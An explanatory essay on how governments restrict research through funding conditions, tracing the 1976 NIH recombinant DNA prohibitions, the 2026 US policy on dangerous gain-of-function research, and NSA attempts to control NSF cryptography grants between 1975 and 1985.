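# Restricting public funding for AI research: lists of unfunded research areas and their precedents in dual-use oversight

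## How funding conditions restrict research

A funding condition is a rule that a researcher or research institution accepts in return for public money. The funder enforces it by withholding or ending that money. Governments have used, or tried to use, such conditions to restrict research that remained legal: genetic engineering and cryptography in the 1970s, later work on human embryos and dangerous pathogens, and now some work on artificial intelligence. The condition usually comes with a list. An unfunded list names research that the funder will not pay for, whether or not it is legal, while a watch list names research that may go ahead only with extra review, reporting or safeguards.

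### Dual-use research

Many of these lists concern dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but produces results that someone could also use to cause serious harm. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) notes that US export rules use the term differently, for items with both civil and military applications. The sense used in research funding goes back to the Fink report, which the US National Research Council published in 2004. Under that definition, research is dual-use if it could reasonably lead to knowledge or products that someone could divert directly, or that could threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. Until 2026 the US government called the life sciences work that worried it most "dual-use research of concern", or DURC.

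The definition needs some threshold of scale, because nearly everything can be misused. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of the kitchen knife, which is used in a large share of knife crime but is not a dual-use technology. They suggest a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm as one possible criterion.

The standard example from biology is research on H5N1, a bird influenza virus. In 2012 two teams published experiments in which they had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between mammals. They were looking for the genetic signs of a strain that could start a pandemic, and they defended the work as a way to protect public health. Critics replied that the teams had created a new pandemic risk in order to study one. Both descriptions fit, because the mutations that would help a surveillance laboratory recognize a dangerous strain would also help a weapon-maker build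 one. Biologists call research that gives an organism new or stronger properties gain-of-function research, and only the part of it that makes pathogens more dangerous is in dispute.

AI research can produce a harmful ability without anyone running a hazardous experiment. A language model, for example, is a program that learns from large amounts of text and can then write text or computer code. Research that makes the model better at rewriting code helps programmers maintain software, but it also helps attackers disguise malicious code, one of the misuses that Grinbaum and Adomaitis list. The researcher may never have thought about this use, because the harmful ability is part of a general one.

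### From the call to the award, and after

*Federal Grants-in-Aid Administration* (2026), a primer from the Congressional Research Service, divides the life of a US federal grant into four stages: the period before the award, the award itself, the running of the project, and the closing accounts and audit. A funder can place restrictions at almost any point in this process, and most policies place them at several.

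The funding process opens with a public call for proposals, which sets out who may apply and for what. An eligibility rule at this stage takes less work than any other restriction because it keeps unwanted proposals from being submitted. Canada has had such a rule since May 2024, described in the Government of Canada's *Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern*. A university may seek a grant to advance a "sensitive technology" only if nobody on the team has ties to institutions connected to military, defence or state security bodies that could threaten Canada's national security. Taking money or in-kind support from one of these institutions counts as a tie.

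CDC's *Overview of Grant Process*, a guide from the US public health agency, lists certifications of compliance with federal statutes among the routine steps an applicant completes before an award. An attestation goes further by requiring the researcher to state whether the project falls under a restriction. The most demanding current example is the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, which the United States Government (2026) issued in July. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research, a category defined by seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, together with significant negative consequences for society. The scientist who leads a project must attest in writing whether it meets the definition, and an official at the institution must certify the application. The first judgment therefore falls to the researcher, who knows the experiment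 best but also has the most to lose by reporting that it meets the definition.

Restrictions therefore add a risk review to the usual merit review, in which a panel of experts scores proposals and the agency may have discretion to depart from the scores. Under the 2026 policy, the agency reviews the attestations and sends any project that could become DGOF research to a single independent body, which should respond within 90 days where practicable. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the negative attestations each year.

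If the agency decides to fund the proposal, it sends a notice of award, a legally binding offer that contains the terms and conditions. The applicant can refuse the offer. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency can impose only conditions that have a basis in statute. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, uses award terms to enforce its safety guidelines on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different sources. In an August 2026 draft, NIH (2026) proposed extending those terms to laboratory work with biohazards more generally, including unmodified natural disease agents.

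Award terms can apply to much more than the project the money pays for. Under the 2026 policy, an institution that takes any federal life sciences money must evaluate all of its life sciences research against the definitions. Each year it must also report to its main federal funder any DGOF or potential DGOF work it does with money from other sources.

Once a project is running, the funder monitors it mainly through the recipient's own reports, with occasional site visits. Canadian funders also check a random subset of funded grants to see whether applicants classified their work correctly, according to guidance from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2025). In the United States, a scientist whose project turns out to meet the DGOF definition must halt it immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. Under the federal grant rules in eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance*, an agency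 can first add conditions to the award of a recipient who doesn't comply. If those cannot fix the problem, the agency may withhold payments, disallow costs, or suspend or terminate the award. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a notice to grant holders, keeps projects already identified as potential DGOF research on hold until NIH has set its own requirements.

An agency can also end an award when the recipient has not breached its terms and no list excludes the research. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) explains that existing rules allow termination, within the limits of the law, when an award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". In May 2026, the White House budget office proposed widening that power and having senior appointees check new awards against the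 President's priorities. Congress has blocked the change until December 11, according to the law firm Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress’s Purse Strings But December Is Coming*. Discretionary termination can discourage research on a subject as effectively as a published list, but it doesn't tell researchers in advance what the funder will refuse.

The last point of control is eligibility for future funding. An agency can start proceedings to debar a recipient from federal awards, and a violation of the 2026 policy can lead to the loss of federal life sciences funding for up to five years. For a laboratory that depends on grants, this threat is far more serious than losing one award. The government may also treat a violation by one researcher as a violation by the employer, which gives universities a strong reason to monitor their own staff's compliance.

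### How a funding condition differs from other controls

A funding condition binds only those who take the money, and the basic penalty for breaking it is losing that money. The United States Government acknowledges in a footnote to the 2026 policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research by all US entities would need further action by statute. It strongly encourages private laboratories without federal grants to follow the rules, and warns that not doing so may affect their chances of federal funding later.

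A criminal ban applies to everyone within the country's jurisdiction, regardless of who funds their work, and the penalty is a fine or prison. For example, US law punishes the development of biological weapons with up to life in prison. Banning research itself is a much bigger step and may run into constitutional limits.

Export controls apply to anyone who sends controlled goods, software or technical knowledge abroad and, under US rules, to anyone who passes controlled technology to a foreign national at home. Violators face fines, prison or the loss of export privileges. The controls mostly exempt fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. A scientist can therefore often legally do research at home that yields products she could not ship abroad.

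Secrecy classification restricts who may learn a result. It mainly binds officials, contractors and others whom the government has cleared to see secrets, who risk losing their clearance and being prosecuted if they disclose them. US nuclear law goes further. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted data on the design of atomic weapons even when someone outside government had produced it. Classified research may be very well funded, so classifying research and refusing to fund it can have opposite effects.

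A journal's refusal to publish is the weakest of these controls. It affects only whether the paper appears in that journal, and it comes after the experiment. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recount that in the H5N1 case, the restrictions on publication lasted a few months and ended once the authors had revised their work. The 2026 policy only suggests that editors could put such manuscripts through stricter review.

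Recipients under the 2026 policy must confirm that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This wording matters because the False Claims Act lets the US government recover money that it paid out on false statements. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) lists possible liability under that act among the risks for institutions. A recipient who falsely attests to compliance can therefore lose more than the grant, though this risk applies only to those who chose to apply for funding.

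### Four ways to draft a list

The drafter of a list can name the materials that scientists study, the experiments they do, the outcomes the drafter fears, or the partners (people and institutions) involved. Each kind of list can be an unfunded list or a watch list.

| The list names | Unfunded | Watched |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Human embryonic stem-cell lines created after August 9, 2001 (US, until 2009) | Named pathogens, under US policies before 2026 |
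| Experiment | Recombinant DNA experiments that the US guidelines of 1976 prohibited | Other recombinant DNA work under the NIH guidelines |
| Outcome | DGOF research (US, 2026) | Potential DGOF research (US, 2026) |
| Partner | Sensitive technology projects with team members tied to listed institutions (Canada, 2024) | Research partnerships under Canada's national security guidelines |

The two Canadian entries cover the same subject but differ in strength. The Government of Canada (2024) describes its partnership guidelines as a means to identify and mitigate risks within a collaboration, which can then proceed. The 2024 policy on affiliations is meant to prevent the grant, but it applies only when a project involves both a listed sensitive subject and a listed institution. The department Public Safety Canada drew up the list of institutions with experts from across the federal government,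 and the Government of Canada calls the approach "country-agnostic".

Real lists often mix types of restriction that require different skills to apply. A grant officer can check a material or a partner against a list of names without understanding the science, but recognising a restricted experiment takes some expertise. Judging an outcome requires a forecast, because the result isn't known at the time of the application. The 2026 US policy covers potential outcomes that relevant experts consider to have a "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Two competent reviewers could easily disagree about whether a given project meets that threshold.

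### Two kinds of error

Any list of restricted research will include some harmless work and omit some dangerous work. A list of pathogens, for example, covers a harmless study of a listed virus but not a dangerous alteration of an unlisted one. Such omissions are a reason to define restrictions by the outcome of the research, and the United States has now moved in that direction. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a shift from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the potential consequences of the research.

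Outcome lists also have gaps, some of them deliberate. Unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, the 2026 policy does not prohibit in silico research (research done entirely by computer), even to design new biological agents. The restriction begins when someone plans to make the agent.

Vague wording can make a funding restriction too lenient and too strict at once. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight of risky pathogen research, thinks the 2026 policy could prove to be either in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says the policy is meant to chill all research on infectious disease. A chilling effect occurs when researchers abandon permitted work because they fear that someone may judge it forbidden.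 It extends the restriction beyond the research listed, and it is hard to measure because proposals that were never written leave no record.

Of 40 projects that US funders suspended in 2025 as possible dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, about half concerned tuberculosis, which 虎嗅网 notes is slow to spread and treatable. Suspending those projects looks like overreach unless they could have produced a treatment-resistant strain, and the count doesn't show how many could have.

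Narrowing a list of unfunded research areas usually means that it blocks less harmless work but misses more dangerous work. Reviewing listed projects instead of refusing to fund them eases this tradeoff, because harmless projects can still be approved. However, review adds delay and paperwork for everyone whose work falls under the list, and it depends on reviewers who can tell harmless projects from dangerous ones.

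Lists of restricted research in fields as different as virology and cryptography can be compared by asking four questions about each: who drafted it, what it covered, what happened to the research, and what escaped it. The drafter may be a group of scientists, a security agency or a legislature, and these differ in what they know and in whether they worry more about restricting too much or too little. Coverage includes how strictly the list restricts research as well as its wording. The research may have stopped, shrunk, moved abroad or found another sponsor. Work can escape because its funding came from a source the condition did not cover or because the definition missed it, and better drafting can fix only the second problem.

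## Recombinant DNA: the prohibited experiments of 1976

In June 1976 NIH prohibited six kinds of recombinant DNA experiment in research it funded and set safety conditions for the rest of the field. The restrictions had begun two years earlier as a request from scientists to one another. By 1982 NIH had lifted most of them.

### From a voluntary pause to a term of the grant

By the early 1970s biologists could put recombinant DNA from two unrelated organisms into a bacterium, which copied the new genes every time it divided. They had moved genes from toads and fruit flies into *Escherichia coli*, many strains of which live in the human gut. Some biologists worried that a bacterium carrying foreign genes might escape from a laboratory and cause disease. Nobody knew of such a case, and NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) calls the hazards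 "purely speculative".

Scientists who did this work raised the alarm. At a conference on nucleic acids in July 1973, the participants voted to send an open letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. The Academy formed a committee, whose members published their own letter in *Science* in July 1974. They asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily defer certain experiments until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to stop the molecules from spreading. They also asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

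That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people attended, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and four attorneys. They agreed that the research should proceed, with precautions matched to the likely hazard of each type of experiment, and that scientists should defer a few experiments.

NIH had created its advisory committee, later known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), in October 1974. The RAC first met right after Asilomar, and on its advice NIH adopted the conference's recommendations as interim rules. Writing permanent rules took most of 1975. A July draft drew many critical letters, most of which called it too lax. In December the members compared three versions and voted on them item by item. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, held a public meeting on the result in February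 1976 and released the final Guidelines on June 23. They took effect the same day for NIH's laboratories, grantees and contractors, according to NIH (1976).

The Guidelines were considerably stricter than Asilomar. For example, the Asilomar wording allowed scientists to clone a segment of the monkey virus SV40 that does not cause cancer in *E. coli* with minimal precautions, while NIH required one of its two highest levels of containment. NIH also lengthened the list of experiments to defer. The bigger change was that breaking the rules now carried a penalty. A scientist who ignored Asilomar faced no sanction, and NIH expected the high level of voluntary compliance to decline over time.

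### The six prohibitions

The RAC accepted that the best available laboratories could probably contain even the most worrying organisms. It prohibited some experiments anyway because the consequences would be so serious if containment failed. The biochemist Maxine Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, set out the list for other scientists. As described by Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, it covered:

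1. experiments with DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, or from cancer-causing viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as a moderate risk
2. the deliberate construction of recombinant DNA containing genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
3. the deliberate use of DNA from plant pathogens in ways likely to make a plant disease more virulent or widen the range of species it attacks
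4. the deliberate release into the environment of any organism containing recombinant DNA
5. the transfer of drug resistance to microbes that do not acquire it naturally, if this could compromise the use of a drug in medicine or agriculture
6. work with more than 10 litres of culture when the recombinant DNA was known to make a harmful product, unless the RAC granted an exception.

For the first item, the RAC used the Center for Disease Control's existing classification, which ranked disease agents from 1 to 5. Classes 3 to 5, which included the smallpox, yellow fever and Lassa viruses, were prohibited, while *Salmonella* and measles, in class 2, were allowed. The items on plant disease and drug resistance were harder to apply because they named outcomes instead of agents.

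In explaining his decision, Fredrickson addressed a proposal from some commentators to prohibit any experiment that made a microbe resistant to any antibiotic. Bacteria routinely become resistant in nature, and geneticists use resistance as a marker to tell which cells have taken up new DNA. *E. coli* had already been reported to acquire resistance to every antibiotic known to work against it. The drafters therefore prohibited only experiments that would give a species a resistance it did not acquire naturally. This covered the dangerous case and still allowed funding for a standard laboratory method.

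Fredrickson was stricter than his committee on releases of recombinant organisms. The RAC had proposed allowing them after a series of controlled tests left no reasonable doubt of safety. Fredrickson prohibited all releases because he thought no recombinant organism was likely to be generally accepted as beneficial in the near future, and he said NIH could change the rule when one was.

### Containment for everything else

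NIH allowed all other recombinant DNA experiments but required stricter containment as the estimated danger increased. For the physical part of containment, it defined four levels, from P1 to P4, and estimated what each would cost a laboratory.

| Level | What the laboratory needed | Estimated cost in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice on open benches | Not significant |
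| P2 | Restricted access during experiments, a steriliser in the building, and safety cabinets for work that produced a lot of airborne droplets | Not significant |
| P3 | Controlled access, air flowing inward from the corridor, and safety cabinets for all work with open vessels | About $5,000 per cabinet, plus $200 per square foot for new air handling |
| P4 | An isolated building or zone with air locks, showers and gas-tight glove boxes | About $750,000 for two rooms of 10 by 20 feet |

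The other part of containment was biological: scientists were to use bacteria that would not survive for long if they escaped. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had spent decades in laboratories and does not usually settle in the human bowel. Ordinary K-12 with suitable carriers for the foreign DNA counted as EK1. For EK2, scientists had to genetically weaken the bacterium or the carrier until the inserted DNA had no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving in a natural environment. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

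The guidelines assigned each experiment a level of physical containment (P) and a level of biological containment (EK). The required levels were generally higher when the source of the foreign DNA was more closely related to humans. Unsorted plant DNA usually needed P2 and EK1, while unsorted DNA from birds or most mammals needed P3 and EK2. Unsorted DNA from adult primate tissue needed either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

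In practice scientists did not have this choice, because by January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, Singer reports. Anyone who wanted to clone DNA from adult primate tissue therefore needed a P4 laboratory, and fewer than 30 facilities in the United States had even the potential to qualify. NIH had considered requiring P4 for all recombinant DNA work but rejected the idea as equivalent to a total prohibition on much of the research. For experiments at the top of the scale, the P4 requirement came close to adding a seventh prohibition.

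### How NIH ran the list

The scientist in charge of a project made the first assessment of its hazards and chose the containment. A biohazards committee at the university or institute then had to certify, with each application and again every year, that the facilities, procedures and training were adequate. NIH's merit-review panel also assessed the hazards itself and referred any question it could not settle to the RAC, which also evaluated the weakened bacteria and approved large-scale work with harmful products.

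NIH staff could not make an award unless the project conformed to the Guidelines, had passed these reviews and came with a signed memorandum of understanding. Laboratories that already had grants had to promise within a set period to comply. Anyone who had built recombinant organisms under the looser Asilomar rules had to petition NIH for special consideration if the new rules required stronger containment.

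NIH usually made grants to institutions, so the institution was answerable for what its scientist did. The scientist had to report serious accidents and illnesses to the local committee and NIH. NIH inspected every P4 facility but visited other laboratories only when it saw a need. At the lower containment levels, NIH therefore relied heavily on what institutions told it, and they relied heavily on what their scientists told them.

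NIH had considered a simpler arrangement, in which a central committee would judge every proposal individually, with no written rules. This would have kept assessments up to date. But there was so much research that the few people competent to judge it would have had to do so almost full-time, and their decisions could have been arbitrary. A written list allowed NIH to leave routine cases to universities and keep its experts for the difficult ones.

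### Research that NIH did not fund

At first the Guidelines bound only research that NIH supported. This limit was one reason NIH did not stop funding recombinant DNA research altogether. NIH reasoned that other sponsors in the United States and abroad could still pay for the experiments, so a complete funding ban would reduce the risk without eliminating it. It also expected a ban to delay medical research and end NIH's influence over safety standards in other countries, several of which were using the Guidelines as a model.

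The gap within the federal government was fairly easy to close. Representatives of all the agencies that funded, performed or regulated recombinant DNA research later joined a special committee (Congressional Research Service, 1982), and other agencies then adopted the Guidelines.

Industry was harder to regulate because NIH had no grants to withhold from a drug company that paid for its own research. NIH met industry representatives on June 2, 1976, three weeks before it released the guidelines, and the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association planned to form a committee to study whether the rules could apply to drug firms. Groups outside government told NIH that they would voluntarily comply with reasonable guidelines suited to their needs, which left them to judge what was reasonable. In July, Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to explore every possible way to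 make all sectors follow the rules.

Congress considered bills to extend the Guidelines to private industry but passed none of them. Some states and localities wrote their own rules, and many companies voluntarily submitted their recombinant DNA work to the RAC and NIH for approval. They probably did so partly because a federal law was still possible and partly because approval from a respected committee would have helped a company whose neighbours were worried. But a company in a place with no local rules could go ahead without submitting its work and break no funding condition.

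### How the prohibitions fell

The drafters set containment high at the start and planned to lower it for a class of experiments only if the assessed risk or the methods changed. They also required a review of the Guidelines at least once a year. Meanwhile, NIH paid for research into the hazards, including experiments under maximum containment to test whether foreign genes could make a harmless microbe harmful.

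A worked example in the 1976 impact statement gives an idea of how little the drafters knew. NIH broke a hypothetical low-risk accident down into eight steps, all of which had to happen before anyone came to harm. It took the first, that the organism contained foreign genes, as certain. It then supposed a 1 in 100 chance that the organism would escape, a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would survive outside, and a 1 in a million chance that it would establish itself somewhere it could multiply. For the remaining four steps, which ran from contact with another living thing to the production of enough harmful protein, NIH had no relevant knowledge and assumed the worst, a probability of one. Multiplying these gives

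1 × 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 10⁻¹²

or one in a trillion. The result looks reassuring until one remembers that it has to be set against the huge number of bacteria in a culture, as NIH itself pointed out. For many real experiments nobody could put a figure on the steps at all.

There were better reasons to expect the danger to be small. Foreign genes usually make a bacterium grow more slowly than its rivals. NIH calculated that an altered strain that made up 90 percent of a population but grew 10 percent more slowly than its natural counterpart would fall to one in a million within 207 generations, or a little over eight days at one generation an hour. NIH also cited an analysis of 36 laboratory outbreaks between 1925 and 1975, with more than 1,000 infections by known disease agents. Everyone who fell ill had been in the laboratory building or had some connection with the laboratory.

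Researchers then tested the risks directly. The best-known test used polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily. Wallace Rowe, a virologist who sat on the RAC, and his NIH colleague Malcolm Martin had the virus's DNA inserted into *E. coli*, and mice fed the living bacteria did not become infected. This was good evidence against one of the original fears, that a gut bacterium could carry a virus into its host. It was much less informative about toxin genes, where the danger is the protein that the bacterium makes.

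In December 1978 NIH issued a major revision of the Guidelines that relaxed many containment levels and allowed its director to grant exceptions to the prohibitions. Further revisions came about every three months. In 1981 two members of the RAC, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the Guidelines voluntary. A working group under the geneticist Susan Gottesman drew up an alternative based on a review of the evidence on risk, and in 1982 NIH adopted a version that kept compliance as a condition of funding but removed the category of prohibited experiments.

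By 1982, the experiments that NIH had prohibited in 1976 were no longer barred from funding outright. Those involving deliberate release, potent toxins or the transfer of drug resistance still needed federal approval case by case. Most of the others had moved into the ordinary containment rules, largely under local committees. Compliance remained a condition of funding.

### The dispute over the lesson

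Many scientists remember this history as a case of successful self-restraint. Researchers stopped their own promising work before anyone had been hurt, accepted strict rules, and used evidence to get them relaxed. Singer (1977), in *Testimony/California State Legislature*, stressed that the precautions were being taken even though no one had shown that the experiments could produce hazardous organisms. Few funding restrictions have come from the people who stood to lose by them, and fewer have included a procedure for revising them.

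Critics answer that the scientists chose a narrow question and answered it well. The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda, and the Guidelines dealt with accidents. NIH listed ten factors that determined how dangerous an experiment might be, such as the hazard of the source organism and the ability of the host to survive in nature. None of the ten concerns the people doing the work or their intentions. Weakened bacteria and sealed rooms protect the public from accidents by careful scientists, but they don't stop someone who means to cause harm and can simply use a stronger strain. The prohibitions on toxin genes and drug resistance did cover some of what a weapon-maker might want, but only in NIH-funded research.

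There is evidence for and against the complaint that the public was left out. Scientists dominated Asilomar and the RAC, which had only one non-scientist, a professor of government, when the Guidelines came out. But the RAC had itself asked for a non-scientist, the press attended its meetings, and consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment took part in the public meeting of February 1976. The timing is harder to defend, because under US law an agency is supposed to assess the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. Fredrickson issued the Guidelines first and invited comments on the draft assessment until October 18, nearly four months after they had taken effect. He argued that delay would make an escape more likely and would discourage scientists outside NIH's reach from adopting the rules.

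Some of the public commentators wanted binding federal regulations, which scientists generally opposed. Fredrickson left the question open and meanwhile kept the rules as terms of funding so that he could change them quickly. This choice partly explains both the flexibility that admirers praise and the narrowness that critics object to. It made the rules easy to relax later, but it also left private industry uncovered and put most decisions in the hands of NIH and the scientists who advised it.

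Using experiments to revise the list would not work equally well for every kind of danger. A committee can lower the containment for a bacterium after an experiment shows that it does not infect mice, but no comparable experiment can show that nobody will misuse a result. If the 1976 list had been about misuse, the RAC would have had much weaker grounds for shortening it. Later lists of dangerous pathogen experiments had this problem.

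### The draft policy of August 2026

The Guidelines are still in force, but the RAC, the committee that wrote them, no longer exists. NIH (2018) proposed in August to remove the RAC from the Guidelines, including its role in reviewing experiments that put recombinant DNA into human patients, and made the change in 2019. Local biosafety committees, which succeeded the biohazards committees of 1976, remained.

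In September 2025 NIH announced a wider reform to address risks beyond recombinant and synthetic DNA, and on August 19, 2026 it published a draft replacement policy. Besides disease agents and genetically modified organisms, the draft covers toxins and prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases. It applies only to those with a known or potential risk to human health, and it excludes modified plants and plant pathogens that do not make people ill. The policy would therefore not cover most work of the kind that the third prohibition of 1976 addressed.

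In 1976 the condition applied to the projects that NIH funded. The draft described in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would require an institution that receives any NIH funding to ensure that all the research it conducts or sponsors complies, whoever pays for it. A senior representative would have to give NIH a written assurance of compliance, which would need NIH's approval and last four years.

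The draft would lighten oversight of low-risk work. A local committee cannot currently delegate its reviews, but the draft would let one or a few members approve certain classes of experiment for the committee, including work with well-characterised cell lines and with natural agents in the second-lowest of four risk groups. NIH would still make the first decision on any request to lower containment for agents in the two highest groups. Institutions would no longer have to report minor accidents to NIH, but according to NIH's comparison of the two sets of rules, they would have to post all incident reports on a public website. Outsiders can currently obtain reports through freedom of information requests.

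The new rules, like those of 1976, would not cover companies and institutes that take no NIH money, but NIH has asked for ideas on how to encourage them to comply voluntarily. It set a comment deadline of October 19, 2026, and has not yet published a final policy. The rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes that policy.

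## Cryptography: the attempt to control grants, 1975 to 1985

The recombinant DNA rules came from scientists who feared accidents in their own laboratories. In cryptography, the science of codes and ciphers, the pressure came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which feared what other governments would do with published results. The NSA intercepts and deciphers foreign communications and protects secret U.S. communications. From 1977, its officials sought a say over university cryptography research funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that supports basic research. They never obtained a list of research areas that the NSF would not fund, but some grants came to include a clause that let officials review results before publication.

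### Public-key cryptography

Until the mid-1970s, governments did most of the serious work on codes. Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, and it was hard to get the key to both of them safely. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this problem. In a public-key system, each user has two related keys, one for encrypting messages and another for decrypting them. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), compared this to a mailbox lock with two combinations. The owner gives one combination to anyone who wants to put a message in and keeps the other, which opens the box, secret.

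In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT turned the idea into a working system, known as RSA. They offered their technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and they received 7,000 requests, according to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014).

According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982), the NSA worried that published research might lead foreign governments to adopt ciphers the agency could not break, show them that their existing ciphers were weak, or help them attack American codes. Cipher machines stay in use for decades, and in 1982 the United States still had some from soon after the Second World War. An advance in public knowledge could therefore make equipment obsolete long before the government planned to replace it.

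But companies also had secrets to protect. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) quotes an estimate that US banks were moving about $400 billion a day by computer. Hellman argued that weak commercial cryptography itself threatened national security.

### The approaches to the NSF

The NSF first heard a claim of NSA control over cryptography funding in June 1975, from a grantee who also worked with the NSA. The grantee told Fred Weingarten, an NSF official in charge of computing grants, that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. Weingarten held up new grants in the field while he asked the NSF's lawyers whether this was true. Six days later they replied that they could find no such law and that the NSA's own legal office knew of none. Pierce describes the episode as an attempt by the NSA to stop all NSF grants for cryptology, but the memos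 published by the House committee show only a claim by one grantee.

On April 20, 1977, two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, visited Weingarten. By his account, they suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. When he replied that his lawyers had found no directive covering research, they said they would have to get a law passed. He agreed to send them cryptography proposals for review, but he would not accept a review that amounted to "Don't support this but I can't tell you why."

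The two agencies then differed over what they had agreed. In May, Corry thanked the NSF for being willing to cooperate in considering "the security implications of grant applications". John Pasta, who headed the NSF division, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this and did not feel qualified to do it. In November he told Corry that the NSF would treat any comment from the NSA as an ordinary technical review, keep it on file, and give the applicant an unsigned copy on request.

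These terms made a secret veto difficult, so Pierce probably goes too far in concluding that the NSA had acquired control of NSF funding for cryptology. The Senate intelligence committee found in April 1978 that the NSA had not pressed the NSF to refuse grants. The House Committee on Government Operations took a harsher view of the correspondence. It found no law, policy or regulation supporting the NSA's claims of authority and had "little doubt about NSA's intentions".

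Reviewing proposals also failed to catch the most important work. NSA staff had approved the application for the NSF grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. The proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat", according to an internal NSA history quoted by Stanford Magazine. Corry had accepted that it was hard to tell where basic research in higher mathematics might lead.

In September 1978 Richard Atkinson, the director of the NSF, suggested that the NSA set up its own unclassified grants programme at universities, worth perhaps $2 million to $3 million. The NSF would then probably support less work in cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, director of the NSA since the summer of 1977, called the idea "most attractive". The plan would have moved sensitive research to a sponsor with a security mission without prohibiting it.

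### Export law and patent secrecy

Researchers also faced threats unrelated to grants. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers, to warn that it might be breaking the law on arms exports. US rules treated cryptographic devices and related technical data as munitions, and anyone who deliberately exported them without a licence risked a $100,000 fine and two years in prison. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate intelligence committee later found that he had written on his own initiative.

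The IEEE went ahead with a symposium at Cornell University that October. Two of Hellman's students had papers to present, but Stanford's lawyer advised against it, partly because the university might find it harder to justify paying a student's legal costs than a professor's. Hellman presented the papers while the students stood on stage, and the government took no action. He had earlier tried to stay out of research areas that concerned the NSA, but its staff would not tell him which ones they were. Naming them could have hinted to foreign governments which codes were weak.

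In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. The department added that a review system with precise rules and procedural safeguards might be lawful. The opinion did not bind the NSA, and Inman disagreed with it. A House subcommittee first made it public in 1980.

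The NSA could also ask the Patent Office to keep an invention secret, and the office had to comply. In April 1978 the NSA used this power against George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had invented an encryption device in NSF-funded research. If he disclosed its principles to anyone except federal agents, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. A second secrecy order covered an inexpensive voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle planned to sell.

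After widely reported protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Inman called Davida's order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print. He had personally authorised Nicolai's after his reviewers disagreed, because he thought the agency should "err on the side of national security" in uncertain cases. The patent law applied only to inventors who sought a patent, and Inman acknowledged that a secrecy order would not have come up if Davida had published in an academic journal.

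### The dispute over Adleman's grant

On August 14, 1980, Bruce Barnes of the NSF telephoned Adleman to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his latest proposal. When Adleman asked why, Barnes said it was an "interagency matter". *Science*, which broke the story, reported that this was apparently the first time the NSF had refused money for reasons unrelated to a proposal's merit. The next day Inman called Adleman to explain that the NSA wanted to fund the work itself.

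Inman told *Science* that the proposals from Adleman and Rivest would be a good start to the NSA's own grants programme. Wallerstein gives as a further reason that the NSA had reviewed both proposals and decided that openly publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security.

Adleman had applied to the NSF and did not want the NSA's money, because he worried that the NSA might classify his work and cut off his funds if he resisted. The choice of sponsor could also matter legally, because under the executive order then in force, the government generally could not classify private research that drew on no classified information unless it acquired a proprietary interest in the product.

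In November the NSF announced that it would continue to support cryptography while coordinating with the NSA, and on December 9 it approved Adleman's grant. The award letter required him to notify the NSF immediately of any results that might need classification and to let it review them. He had to delay publication for up to 60 days while the government completed the review. If the government classified the results, he had to help secure his notes and papers. The NSF added that it expected this to happen very rarely.

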